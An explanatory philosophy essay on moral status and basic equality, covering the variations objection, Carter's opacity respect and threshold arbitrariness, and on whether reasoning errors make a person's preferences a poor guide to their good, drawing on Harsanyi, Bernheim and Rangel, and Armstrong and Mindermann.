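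One could also argue that we should treat babies as if they were persons, for example because we cannot tell exactly when a child becomes one. *The problem of the Kantian line* compares this to a basket of white beads that look identical, though one is a natural pearl. Anyone sensible would look after them all. That is a reason to be careful with every bead, but it does not show that every bead is valuable. If this were the only reason to protect babies, they would not matter for their own sake.

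A baby will normally learn to reason, and perhaps that potential already gives it full moral status. Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. Defenders of the argument reply that potential often affects how we should treat someone. For example, we give extra lessons to a child who might become a great musician, and we would wrong children if we did not prepare them to vote one day. These examples show that potential can create some moral claims, but not that it creates the same claims as the developed ability. The argument also applies to early fetuses, which some people welcome and others think goes too far. It does not support full moral status for someone with a severe and permanent cognitive disability.

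Kagan tries to cover this last case with "modal personhood", the fact that someone could have been a person (a being with advanced mental capacities). A man who suffered brain damage at birth could easily have had ordinary abilities, and Kagan thinks this raises his status above that of an animal with a similar mind, though perhaps not to the level of other adults. Lloyd compares two poor children. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth, while the other's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich but has no stronger claim to help. It is hard to see why nearly having a capacity should matter more than nearly having money.

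Perhaps every human being has full moral status because they belong to a species whose members are typically rational. This would cover babies and people with cognitive disabilities without appealing to what they might become. But species membership depends on things like ancestry and DNA, which don't seem morally important in themselves. McMahan imagines scientists giving some chimpanzees much greater intelligence. If these "Superchimps" came to outnumber ordinary chimps, the typical chimp would be highly intelligent, and on this view the ordinary ones would gain a higher status although nothing about them had changed.

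Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status, and other philosophers base it on membership of the human community. Relationships do create duties, which is why a father has a special reason to protect his daughter, but her moral status should give everyone a reason to protect her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if her status came only from her relationships, an intelligent Martian with no ties to humanity would have no such reason. And if living in a human community were enough for full moral status, pet dogs would have it too.

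Lloyd sees a dilemma for anyone who ranks humans above animals. If status depends on actual capacities, some disabled people will have a much lower status than other humans. If it depends on something else, such as species or the capacities a being might have had, it is hard to explain why that matters so much. Lloyd would rather give all sentient beings the same status. The drawback is that a dog's pain then counts as much as an equal human pain, and a baby born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness has no moral status at all.

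Equal status would not always mean equal priority. If people without cognitive disabilities usually have more welfare at stake, we might usually have to treat their toothaches first. Lloyd accepts that a consequentialist might say this, but thinks it far less objectionable than saying that the same pain matters less when a disabled person feels it. We would also still have to find out how much a toothache would affect each person's welfare, because a test of reasoning cannot measure that.

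## Why would better reasoning not bring higher moral status?

Kantians think the gambler has full moral status because he can reason, however badly he does it. But some people can reason better than others, and if this ability gives people higher moral status than mice, having more of it might give some people higher status than others.

### The variations objection

Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, explains the problem with an analogy. Suppose someone believed that tall beings matter more than short ones, and that everyone over six feet tall is a first-class citizen. This view is coherent, but if being taller is better below six feet, it is hard to see why a person of seven feet should have the same status as a person of six feet one. Anyone who bases status on rationality instead of height must likewise explain why being more rational stops mattering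 above the threshold. Philosophers call this the variations objection.

The objection creates a presumption against equality that a good enough explanation could overturn. Even philosophers who want to base equality on rationality take the objection seriously. Christiano (2014), for example, accepts that it threatens to make the idea of equal status incoherent.

Basing moral status on a different ability does not help much. Some philosophers choose the capacity to care, but some people have a greater capacity to care than others, as Floris (2023) points out in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*.

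If moral status depended on a property that a being either has or lacks, better reasoning would not raise the status of a being that already had it. Harry Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other animals in having second-order volitions, which are desires about which of their desires should move them to act. A gambler has one if he wants to keep betting but wants to act on his desire to go home instead. Arneson imagines a deer in heat that briefly feels revulsion at its usual desire to graze and wants that desire to stop, though it hasn't reflected on anything. The deer seems to meet Frankfurt's condition, but it is hardly a person.

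The ability to set goals has the same weakness. Arneson describes a being with very little brain power that sets the goal "lunch, now" three times in its life, once a decade. It can set goals, but few people would think it the equal of an ordinary adult. We seem to value persons for their ability to choose sensible goals at a reasonable pace while weighing complicated considerations, and that ability clearly comes in degrees.

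Some moral theories don't need to show that all persons have the same status. Singer thinks that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. This may still favour some people, since a creative genius might have richer interests than the rest of us. David Gauthier thought that moral rules are the limits on behaviour that self-interested people would rationally agree to. His theory doesn't imply that people have equal status, so he doesn't need to explain why they would, but it gives little protection to people with little power to help or harm others.

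### Williams's dilemma

Kant wrote that he once despised "the know-nothing rabble", until Rousseau corrected him and he learned to honour ordinary people. In Kant's later ethics, everyone has dignity because everyone is free to do what they judge to be right, even against their strongest inclinations.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams saw a dilemma in Kant's account of moral freedom. If moral freedom is a natural ability, people will have it to different degrees, like any other ability. Some understand moral problems better, and some find it easier to resist temptation. Kant could say instead that moral freedom belongs to a self that lies beyond all possible experience. Psychologists then couldn't show that people have it unequally, but no one could show that they have it equally either, or that all humans have such a self and dogs don't.

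A Kantian might look for a natural ability so simple that everyone has it equally, perhaps the ability to do one's best to follow one's conscience, even if one judges wrongly. Arneson replies that genes and upbringing make this easier for some people than for others, and that even the ability to try probably varies. Kant sometimes suggests that nobody can know another person's deepest motives, or even their own. That would be a good reason not to rank people by how moral they are, but Arneson observes that our inability to measure a difference doesn't show that people are equal.

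Williams concluded that demands for equality cannot rest on people having equal abilities. In *Speciesism and the idea of equality*, Bonnie Steinbock explains that he thought people were equal only in all being human. He did not think species membership was important in itself, but that it reminds us of things people share that do matter, such as the capacity to feel pain and the desire for self-respect. But many animals feel pain too, so this answer does less to explain why people should have a higher status than animals.

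### Rawls's range property

Rawls looked for a property that people have equally even though their abilities differ. He thought persons have two important capacities, one for a conception of the good (a view of what is worth pursuing in life) and one for a sense of justice (an effective desire to act on fair principles). People have these capacities to different degrees, but everyone who has both to at least a certain minimum meets that minimum equally. Rawls called this kind of all-or-nothing property a range property. His example was being inside a circle, since a point near the centre is no more inside it than a point near the edge.

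The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks Rawls was right to look for a range property but left two gaps in his argument. The first concerns why the threshold matters morally. Anyone can invent a range property, such as being more than ten metres long or having solved at least one of the four puzzles described earlier, and most have no moral importance.

The second gap is that Rawls does not explain why the abilities beneath the range property should become irrelevant once someone is inside the range. A university can pass everyone who gets at least 40% in an exam and still give a prize for the highest mark. Likewise, even if Rawls is right that everyone above the minimum is a person, it does not follow that persons are equal. Arneson asks what mistake someone would make by thinking that the difference between the most perceptive saint and the most brutish villain is as important as the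 difference between that villain and a being that just falls short of personhood.

### Carter's answer: opacity respect

Carter tries to fill both gaps with an account of respect. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), he argues that we respect people by treating them as "opaque". His argument has roughly four steps.

Carter holds that before we can owe a being this kind of respect, we have to know that it has the minimum abilities an agent needs, such as weighing reasons and acting on them. So he allows us to look at people's abilities, but only to find out whether they meet the minimum.

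Once people meet the minimum, we stop evaluating them. We know that some are more capable than others, but we don't act on any assessment of how capable they are. Carter calls this "evaluative abstinence" in a summary of a later talk, PhilEvents' *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect*.

The reason to stop is dignity. Agents have dignity because of what they can do, but Carter thinks they also need outward dignity, which is roughly the ability to face other people as agents without those people inspecting the mental processes behind their choices. Reading someone's diary is a similar intrusion, and it can be wrong even if everything in the diary reflects well on the writer. Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, finds a further reason in Carter's argument. We praise, blame and resent people only because we see them as agents. If the gambler's wife came to see him only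 as a set of biases and weak impulses, she might stop resenting him for losing the rent and start managing him instead.

Finally, Carter infers that persons are equal. The threshold matters because beings above it have a dignity that calls for respect, and the differences above it don't count because respecting those beings means not acting on them. This also has consequences for politics, where some egalitarians want the state to compensate people born with little talent. Officials would first have to identify those people, and Carter thinks the state should not make that kind of judgment about its citizens.

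### Teachers, employers and governments

People judge each other's abilities all the time, so Carter has to say when opacity is required. He developed the idea mainly as an account of how a state should treat its citizens. Christopher Nathan replied with two challenges, which Carter discusses in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019).

Nathan argues that if only the state has to treat people as opaque, the view is weaker than Carter supposed. Carter would object if a government ranked everyone in a town by talent and sent money to those at the bottom, but he would have no objection if a billionaire did the same. Carter could say that anyone who promotes equality acts on behalf of the state, so the billionaire has to treat people as opaque too. But then the view seems absurdly strong, because it would rule out many ordinary judgments people make about each other.

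Carter answers by separating two versions of his view. On the "state only" version, opacity applies only between the state and its citizens. On the "twofold" version, opacity also requires individuals not to assess each other's basic abilities as agents, and it requires the state to ignore some non-basic abilities too. So the billionaire could still assess who is good at business, but not who is better at being an agent.

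Suppose a teacher gives one pupil an A in algebra and another a D. On the twofold version, this seems fine if the teacher works for a private school, since algebra isn't a basic ability of agents. A teacher in a state school is a harder case, because the state must also ignore some non-basic abilities. It would be odd if governments couldn't set algebra exams, so Carter needs a principled way to exclude skills like algebra from the abilities the state must ignore.

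An employer who asks applicants for an accounting job to balance a set of books is also testing a particular skill. A test of general reasoning comes closer to assessing their agency, because general reasoning is part of what makes someone an agent. Carter could say that the employer is only predicting who will do the job well. But then how people use an assessment matters, as well as which ability they assess.

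If a government gave every adult a reasoning score and treated high scorers first in hospitals, doing so would be wrong on both versions of Carter's view. This case matters most for moral status, since the government would give less weight to some people's pain because they reason less well.

Courts are a problem for Carter because they look closely at how people's minds work, and we usually think they should. In English common law, a killer who lost self-control because someone provoked him could be guilty of manslaughter rather than murder. Kirby argues that a court that accepts this defence has judged the killer's agency to be impaired but still holds him responsible. Examining how a person's mind works therefore doesn't have to stop us from seeing them as an agent.

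Bennett (2018) defends Carter in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*. His main question is whether courts should force serious repeat offenders to take drugs that would make them less likely to commit crimes. He argues that this would fail to respect them, because it involves working out how to adjust them and then using that knowledge on them. Opacity sometimes requires us to refrain from acknowledging what we can see about how people work, but it doesn't require us to be ignorant of it or to pretend to be. According to Kirby, Bennett thinks defences like provocation are compatible with this, because the court is only trying to establish what the defendant really did and can answer for.

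Kirby replies that a court can't establish this without assessing how much control the defendant had, so respecting someone's agency sometimes requires us to assess their capacities. This seems right about the courtroom. Opacity could still be a sound rule for most of what states do, but if it has exceptions, Carter needs something more basic than opacity to explain them.

### Does opacity assume the equality it should explain?

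If we owe people opacity because they are equals, we can't also use opacity to explain why they are equals. This limits how we can answer a citizen who reasons brilliantly and asks why the government shouldn't take her abilities into account. We could reply that citizens are equals, and equals shouldn't rank each other in this way. Bennett says something like this when he calls opacity a necessary part of relating to one another as equals. That may be a good description of how equals behave, but it doesn't explain what makes them equals.

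Kirby suggests that Carter's argument may be circular in another way. On one reading, a person has reached the threshold when she has a right to opacity. She has that right because of her outward dignity, which she has because of her dignity as an agent. But she has dignity as an agent because she has reached the threshold, so we have learned nothing about where the threshold is or why it is there.

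In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), Carter replies to his critics that range properties are common in social life, and that we can have good reasons to consider only them without denying the underlying differences. He also argues that societies construct people's moral or political status, and that they ought to make it depend on the range property alone. A society does something similar when it gives everyone over 18 one vote, even though some are much older than others.

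A society could therefore coherently treat everyone above the minimum as equals, but another could just as coherently rank them, so Carter still needs a reason to prefer equality. His reason is respect, so he needs to explain, without assuming that people are equal, why respect requires opacity. He might appeal to the harm of exposure. Even people who would get high scores may not want the state to inspect their minds, so everyone has a reason to want opacity, whether or not they are equals.

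But that would show only that everyone deserves some opacity, and Kirby doubts that everyone must deserve the same amount. If the point of opacity is to protect agency, it might be more important to protect people who have more agency. The variations objection would then apply to opacity itself. Having equal status is also different from having a duty to treat people as if they had it. Carter can accept this if societies construct status, since on his view there is no deeper ranking to ignore. Someone who thinks, like Kagan, that status depends directly on a being's abilities will say that Carter has told us to ignore the ranking without showing that there isn't one.

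### Is the threshold arbitrary?

Even if everyone above the threshold is equal, we still have to say where the threshold is. Suppose we could measure the ability to reason on a scale from 0 to 10, and that full moral status begins at 5. It is hard to see why a being at 5 should have it when a being at 4.9 does not. This is the arbitrariness objection. It concerns the line between persons and other beings, unlike the variations objection, which concerns differences among persons.

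Many philosophers, including Rawls and Carter, reply that the threshold is merely vague. There is no exact height at which someone becomes tall, but some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't. Similarly, ordinary adults are clearly persons and mice clearly aren't, even if we are unsure about some beings in between. If so, we could just be careful with the uncertain cases.

Floris and Timmer (2025), in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, give two reasons to reject this reply. The first is that a grey area has edges too. If it runs from 4 to 6, we can ask why a being at 4 is a borderline case when a being at 3.9 is not. Floris and Timmer think that making the edges vague as well doesn't help, because the grey area must stop somewhere or it would spread over the whole scale. The second reason is that the stakes are too high. Vagueness matters little in a rule like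 "you can play outside until it gets dark", but it matters a great deal in a rule that decides whether others may sacrifice a being for their own benefit.

The second reason seems stronger than the first, because many vague words have no clear point where the doubtful cases begin. But vagueness explains only why we can't find an exact line, not why a small difference in ability should ever make a huge difference in how much a being matters.

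Another reply is that having even a little of some ability is enough for full moral status. Kirby reads Christiano as taking this approach. Less intelligent animals can't reflect at all on the rules that govern their behaviour and beliefs, but above a certain level of intelligence a being can do so at least a little. This would explain why the threshold is where it is. But Kirby argues that the variations objection applies to this ability too, because some people reflect better than others.

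Floris and Timmer doubt that even the first threshold can be justified. Physics can explain why water freezes at 0°C at normal pressure, but nobody has a comparable theory of how much memory, understanding and choice add up to the smallest possible amount of autonomy. They also reject a comparison with the pass mark in an exam. A university can set a pass mark by convention, but if conventions decided who had moral status, they could be used to support prejudice against anyone.

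### Moderate discontinuity

Floris and Timmer conclude that we need thresholds and have to accept that they are arbitrary. They think we should respond by making the thresholds matter less. On their "moderate discontinuity" view, beings just above a threshold have at most a moderately higher status than beings just below it. Any large difference in status must come mainly from how far apart the beings are on the scale.

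In Floris and Timmer's example, the threshold is at 5, a dolphin is at 4, a three-year-old child is at 6 and an adult is at 10. Suppose we add a mouse at 1 and use a being's status to decide how much weight to give its interests. The table compares the usual view, on which crossing the threshold makes a big difference, with two possible versions of the moderate view. Only the dolphin's and child's numbers in the top row of status figures are theirs; the rest are made up to fit the views they describe.

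| | Mouse | Dolphin | Child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Status with a big jump | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Status with a moderate jump, all persons equal | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Status with a moderate jump, persons unequal | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

With a big jump, the child's pain counts two and a half times as much as the dolphin's, although the child and the dolphin are close together on the scale. With a moderate jump, it counts 1.75 times as much, but if all persons are equal, the adult's pain then also counts only 1.75 times as much. Raising the adult's status to 11 would make the adult's pain count almost three times as much as the dolphin's, but it would also make it count more than the child's.

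So we cannot hold both that all persons are equal and that they all matter far more than the animals closest to them in ability. Floris and Timmer would keep the first claim and give up the second. On their view, small benefits to people, such as entertainment or a modest medical improvement, could not justify harming dolphins or apes, and protecting their habitats could sometimes outweigh important human interests, such as expanding farms.

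The drawback is smaller for animals further down the scale. In the third row, a person's pain still counts seven times as much as a mouse's. So the argument allows a large gap between people and mice, but it rules out the view that every other animal is far below people.

It also depends on the claim that an arbitrary line shouldn't have large effects. We accept some arbitrary lines that do, such as the voting age. Someone a day too young can't vote, although a day makes no difference to anyone's judgment. But a voting age is a practical device, and a 17-year-old will usually get the vote later. A dolphin will never cross the threshold, so the case for softening the line is stronger for dolphins. None of this answers the variations objection. Floris and Timmer show what follows if persons are equal, but a believer in hierarchy could accept their whole argument and choose the bottom row.

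### Equality relative to ability

Kirby suggests that we stop trying to ignore differences in ability and look for an equality that is compatible with them. For example, boxes with capacities from one to a hundred cubic metres can hold very different amounts, but they have the same potential relative to their size, because each can be empty, half full or completely full.

Kirby takes this idea from an early paper by the philosopher Herbert Spiegelberg, who thought that the moral value of an effort depends on how much of their ability a person puts into it. Suppose one woman could do at most 100 units of good in her life and does 60, while another could do at most 10 and does 6. The first has done much more good, but both have achieved 60% of what they could. Each could have achieved anything from 0% to 100%, so neither had an advantage on this measure. On this view, a poor reasoner and a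 brilliant one are morally equal if both do their best.

This avoids the variations objection, because greater ability raises both what people can achieve and what we can expect of them. But this kind of equality may not have the right consequences. Kirby tentatively suggests that people who can achieve equal moral value should also, as far as possible, have equal opportunities to make a difference in the world. Another argument would be needed to show that their pain matters equally.

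Relative equality may also include too many beings. Arneson's creature that wants lunch once a decade could perhaps achieve 100% of its tiny potential. Kirby could reply that the creature can't do anything of ethical value, so it has no potential to fulfil. But then we would have to decide how much understanding a being needs before its actions have ethical value, which looks like another threshold. Kirby presents the proposal as a direction for research rather than a complete defence of equality.

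### Does equality need a basis?

The political theorist Anne Phillips rejects the search for a basis for equality. She thinks equality is a commitment we make and a claim we press on each other, and that it shouldn't depend on people having any particular property. People who made equality depend on reason often decided that women, slaves or colonized peoples weren't rational enough. Even a low minimum excludes some people and gives others the power to decide who they are.

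This history is a good reason to distrust tests of personhood, especially when the people who set them stand to gain from the results. But we still have to say whom the commitment covers. If it covers all humans and no chimpanzees, a critic can ask why, and any answer seems to bring back some property that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Phillips could say that the commitment leaves open what we owe to animals, but she would also need an answer for anyone who refuses to make it. Carter thinks that only an empirical property can ground equal status, and he has a range property in mind.

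Arneson considers a more modest proposal, which is to treat people equally unless there is a good reason not to, and to recognize that we could rarely rank them reliably. The weak correlations between reasoning tasks support the second point, and the people doing the ranking would have biases of their own. A government that tried to give more weight to the interests of better reasoners would make many mistakes, probably self-serving ones.

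Arneson thinks that this leaves out part of what most people believe, which is that equality is more than a useful policy for a world where minds are hard to measure. If a perfect test showed that the gambler reasoned worse than everyone else in the casino, they would still think that his toothache mattered as much as anyone's. People can keep that conviction without knowing its basis, just as they knew cruelty was wrong long before anyone had a theory of why. But Arneson could not find a version of the threshold view that explains the conviction, and he counts it in utilitarianism's favour that utilitarianism does not need such a view.

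## Do reasoning errors make a person's preferences a poor guide to their good?

Suppose a gambler's interests count as much as anyone's. A friend who wants to help him still has to find out what those interests are, and the obvious way is to look at what he wants. He now wants to bet the rent money on red, but only because he has misjudged the odds, so she doubts that the bet would be good for him.

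If the friend gives his preference little weight for that reason, she is treating it as poor evidence of his interests, not treating those interests as less important. She may do this for his sake. A casino owner who thinks a fool's losses don't matter, by contrast, is discounting the fool's interests. Even if the friend is right about what is good for him, she may have no right to stop him from betting, but she first needs some way to tell which of his preferences to trust.

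### What would he want if he made no mistakes?

In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), the economist John Harsanyi took a person's own preferences to be the final measure of what is good for them, but he thought it absurd that we should have to satisfy preferences that rest on mistakes. So he distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew every relevant fact, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best frame of mind for making a rational choice.

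The gambler's manifest preference is to bet. If he would keep the rent money once he understood how the wheel works, his true preference is to keep it. If he would still bet because he loves the thrill, his friend was wrong to discount what he said.

Harsanyi also left some true preferences out of his calculations, including those that come from sadism, envy and malice. He excluded them because, in his view, utilitarian morality rests on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. The exclusion does not depend on error, since a sadist may know exactly what he will enjoy.

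Philosophers have developed similar ideas into full-information accounts of a person's good. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. The two may need different things. A fully informed gambler would have no use for a book about probability, but he might want his actual self to read one.

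On these accounts, the friend can say that the gambler is wrong about his own good without judging him by her own tastes. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind them, that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own. Not everyone agrees that informed desires make things good. Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) discusses James Griffin's view that it is reasonable to desire only what is already desirable, valuable or good. If Griffin is right, an informed desire can still be evidence of what is good for the gambler, much as an experienced taster's opinion is evidence about a wine.

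### Problems with the ideal adviser

A full-information account works well for the gambler, who lacks one fact, but it is much harder to apply to a choice between whole lives. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no single adviser could have all the experiences that such a choice requires. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser has to know what living each one is like, but some experiences rule out others. Part of growing up in an Amish community is not knowing much about the alternatives, so an adviser who has already lived as a film star could not find out what growing up there is like by joining the community later.

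One could imagine wiping the adviser's memory before each life and restoring everything at the end. But she would then have to compare the lives with some temperament, and it is unclear whose. A cautious adviser and an adventurous one might remember the same lives and rank them differently. In an essay in Sen and Williams's book, the philosopher Jon Elster raises a related worry about a more modest proposal, which is to bring people up in the countryside every second year so that they could choose well between country and city. He thinks they would be better informed but have less character.

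The adviser might also care about very different things than the person she advises. Norlin (1995), reviewing Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains that Rosati thinks a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Someone who had lived thousands of lives might find the gambler's friendships dull and his hobbies pointless, and he could reasonably ask why her opinion should matter to him. In Sobel's more disturbing version of this problem, the adviser might think of the gambler's limited life as we think of life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that he would be better off dead.

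In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends the account against Rosati, who objects that it identifies people with their current motives, although their ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of their motives too. If so, the adviser starts with the gambler's ideals as well as his cravings. This makes her less of a stranger to him at the beginning, but her later experiences could still change her beyond recognition.

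The objections are weaker if we correct particular errors instead of appealing to an all-knowing adviser. The friend can tell the gambler that past spins don't affect the next one and see whether he still wants to bet. She doesn't need to know what he would think after a thousand lives. This approach is less ambitious than Harsanyi's definition, and it works only when we can identify an error.

### The diner who takes whatever comes first

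Sometimes a person's choices conflict even though they have every relevant fact. Joe eats in a cafeteria that serves cream cake and fruit. He takes whichever is at the front of the counter, although he can see both and has eaten both many times. It is hard to believe that their position affects how good they are for him, but we can't tell from this whether his mistake is taking the cake or taking the fruit.

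The same difficulty arises with money. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) cites an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug as a gift and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the mug's median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Students seem to feel the loss of a mug more strongly than the gain of one. Even if the difference is irrational, $3.12 might be too low or $7.12 might be too high.

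In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that we treat one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. Bernheim prefers to define welfare by choice because he sees serious difficulties both in inferring well-being from choices and in measuring it directly.

Suppose the cafeteria also sells a stale sandwich, which Joe never takes if he can have cake or fruit. Suppose too that he would pay up to 20 cents extra for whichever dessert is at the front. The table shows what the rule implies.

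| Joe's options | Cake at the front | Fruit at the front | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake or fruit | Cake | Fruit | Undecided |
| Cake or sandwich | Cake | Cake | Cake is better |
| Fruit or sandwich | Fruit | Fruit | Fruit is better |
| Cake with 50 cents, or fruit | Cake and money | Cake and money | Cake with 50 cents is better |

So Joe's preferences are still of some use despite his inconsistency. His choices show that the sandwich is worse for him than either dessert, and that 50 cents is enough to outweigh the effect of position. Similarly, if one person valued the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller, the rule would rank the mug above $2 and below $10, but would not rank it against $5. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as inconsistencies like these shrink, the rule's results approach those of ordinary economics, which treats people as consistent.

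The rule can handle even circular preferences. Suppose someone takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and takes A when all three are on offer. The rule ranks A above B and B above C, because the person never takes the lower option when the higher one is available. It does not rank A against C, because the person takes C when only those two are on offer but A when all three are. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the resulting ranking never contains a cycle.

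The rule doesn't settle whether Joe should have cake or fruit. It also doesn't rule out mistakes that a person makes every time. If Joe always chose fish that he didn't know was contaminated, the rule would rank the fish above everything else on the menu. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow us to discard "suspect" choices, in which someone misunderstood what the options were. Their example is an American tourist in Britain who looks left, sees no cars and steps into the road. This choice doesn't show that the tourist wanted to be hit by a car coming from the right.

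Much of the gambler's behaviour is suspect in this way, since he thinks he is choosing a bet that will probably win. But discarding suspect choices won't settle every conflict. Suppose he understands the odds, decides at breakfast to stay at home, and at midnight wants to play. One person might say that he sees things clearly at breakfast, and another that he remembers how exciting roulette is only when he is at the table. He could tell us at breakfast which of his choices to trust, but that would be another choice made at breakfast. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that appealing to choices between choices leads to a regress unless we already know which kind of choice to favour.

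### Is there a rational agent inside Joe?

Many behavioural economists want to say more than this about Joe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler want to make people better off by their own judgement. They describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This is close to Harsanyi's idea of true preferences. Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats each person as an error-free reasoner trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that economists have given no reason to believe in this "inner rational agent".

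To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much pleasure the cake would give him. If he concludes that health matters more, he will take the fruit. But the facts and his values may not settle how to weigh health against pleasure. In that case, he could take whatever is at the front because he feels drawn to it, as Joe does, without breaking any principle of good reasoning. So even a perfect reasoner might choose cake on some days and fruit on others, depending on which is at the front.

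If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner could make up a ranking and stick to it, but this would not reveal a preference that Joe had all along. Treating the slow, reflective part of Joe's mind as the inner agent does not help either. Infante and colleagues point out that reflective thinking probably evolved to support older, automatic processes. It may be good at solving particular problems without having a complete set of preferences of its own.

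Reflection does sometimes help people find a mistake in their preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed a leading theory of rational choice, discovered that his own choices between some imaginary gambles violated it. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
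| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But tickets 12–100 make no difference to either choice, because the prizes on them are the same for Gambles 1 and 2 and the same for Gambles 3 and 4. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage decided he preferred Gamble 3 after all and felt he had corrected an error.

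Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Some energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest, though we can safely assume they would rather pay less. The gambler's case is similar if he is betting only to win money, since we can calculate that the bet loses on average. We can't make such a calculation for cake and fruit, so the objection is strongest where people weigh different kinds of good against each other.

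### Could we find out by watching for longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot separate a person's preferences from their biases using behaviour alone, however much data the observer has.

They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives a score to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and all their biases. We can observe only the behaviour, π, so an account of the person fits the evidence whenever *p*(*R*) = π. But for any *R*, we can find a planner that fits. For example, the planner could ignore the scores and always produce π.

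Suppose Nell always takes cake. Here are three explanations of what she does:

| Explanation | Score for cake | Score for fruit | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 2 | 1 | Takes the highest score |
| Anti-rational | −2 | −1 | Takes the lowest score |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the scores are |

On the anti-rational explanation, Nell would rather have fruit but reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Offering her more choices won't rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann define the opposite of a planner by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Reversing both the goals and the planner therefore leaves behaviour the same in every situation. Someone who wanted to help Nell would give her cake on one explanation and fruit on the other, and no observation of her behaviour could show which was right.

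The anti-rational explanation is hard to dismiss as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one, since the program only needs to put a minus sign in front of the goals and another in front of the planner. Explanations like the indifferent one may be even simpler than the true one, because they contain little more than a description of what the person does. A realistic account must also specify the person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what they would pay for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that such explanations are simpler than the true one, and all their simplicity results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a strange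 language in which the true explanation was the shortest.

They also give a less bizarre example than the anti-rational diner. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by losing, and has inferred from his confidence that he holds the unlikely pair. She makes the same move in both stories, even though her goals are opposite.

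We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, or by asking her. But to draw conclusions, we have to assume that she usually gets what she wants in simple situations, or that she usually tells the truth about her feelings. Observation alone cannot justify assumptions like these, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which goals a person is likely to have.

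One common assumption is that people choose better options more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of each option's value. If cake is worth 2 to Nell and fruit is worth 1, she would take cake about 73% of the time. This excludes the anti-rational explanation, but it treats all errors as random. Joe's choices are not random, so an observer who used this model might conclude that he deeply values food from the front of the counter. To avoid that, the observer could assume that nobody cares about a dessert's position for its own sake. The observer could also assume that regret usually signals a mistake, which would help with the gambler if he regretted every late night at the casino.

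These assumptions are reasonable, and almost everyone makes them. People often agree about who is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that they share assumptions of this kind. But when psychologists tested people on a version of Savage's problem, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So the theorem gives us no reason to suspect that Nell secretly hates cake, but anyone who calls another person's preference a bias is relying partly on a view about what people ought to want. That view is most likely to be wrong when the two have led very different lives.

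### Preferences that adapt to a lack of options

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster uses this story to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, yet if we measured his good only by his preferences, we would have to say that he loses nothing by going without them.

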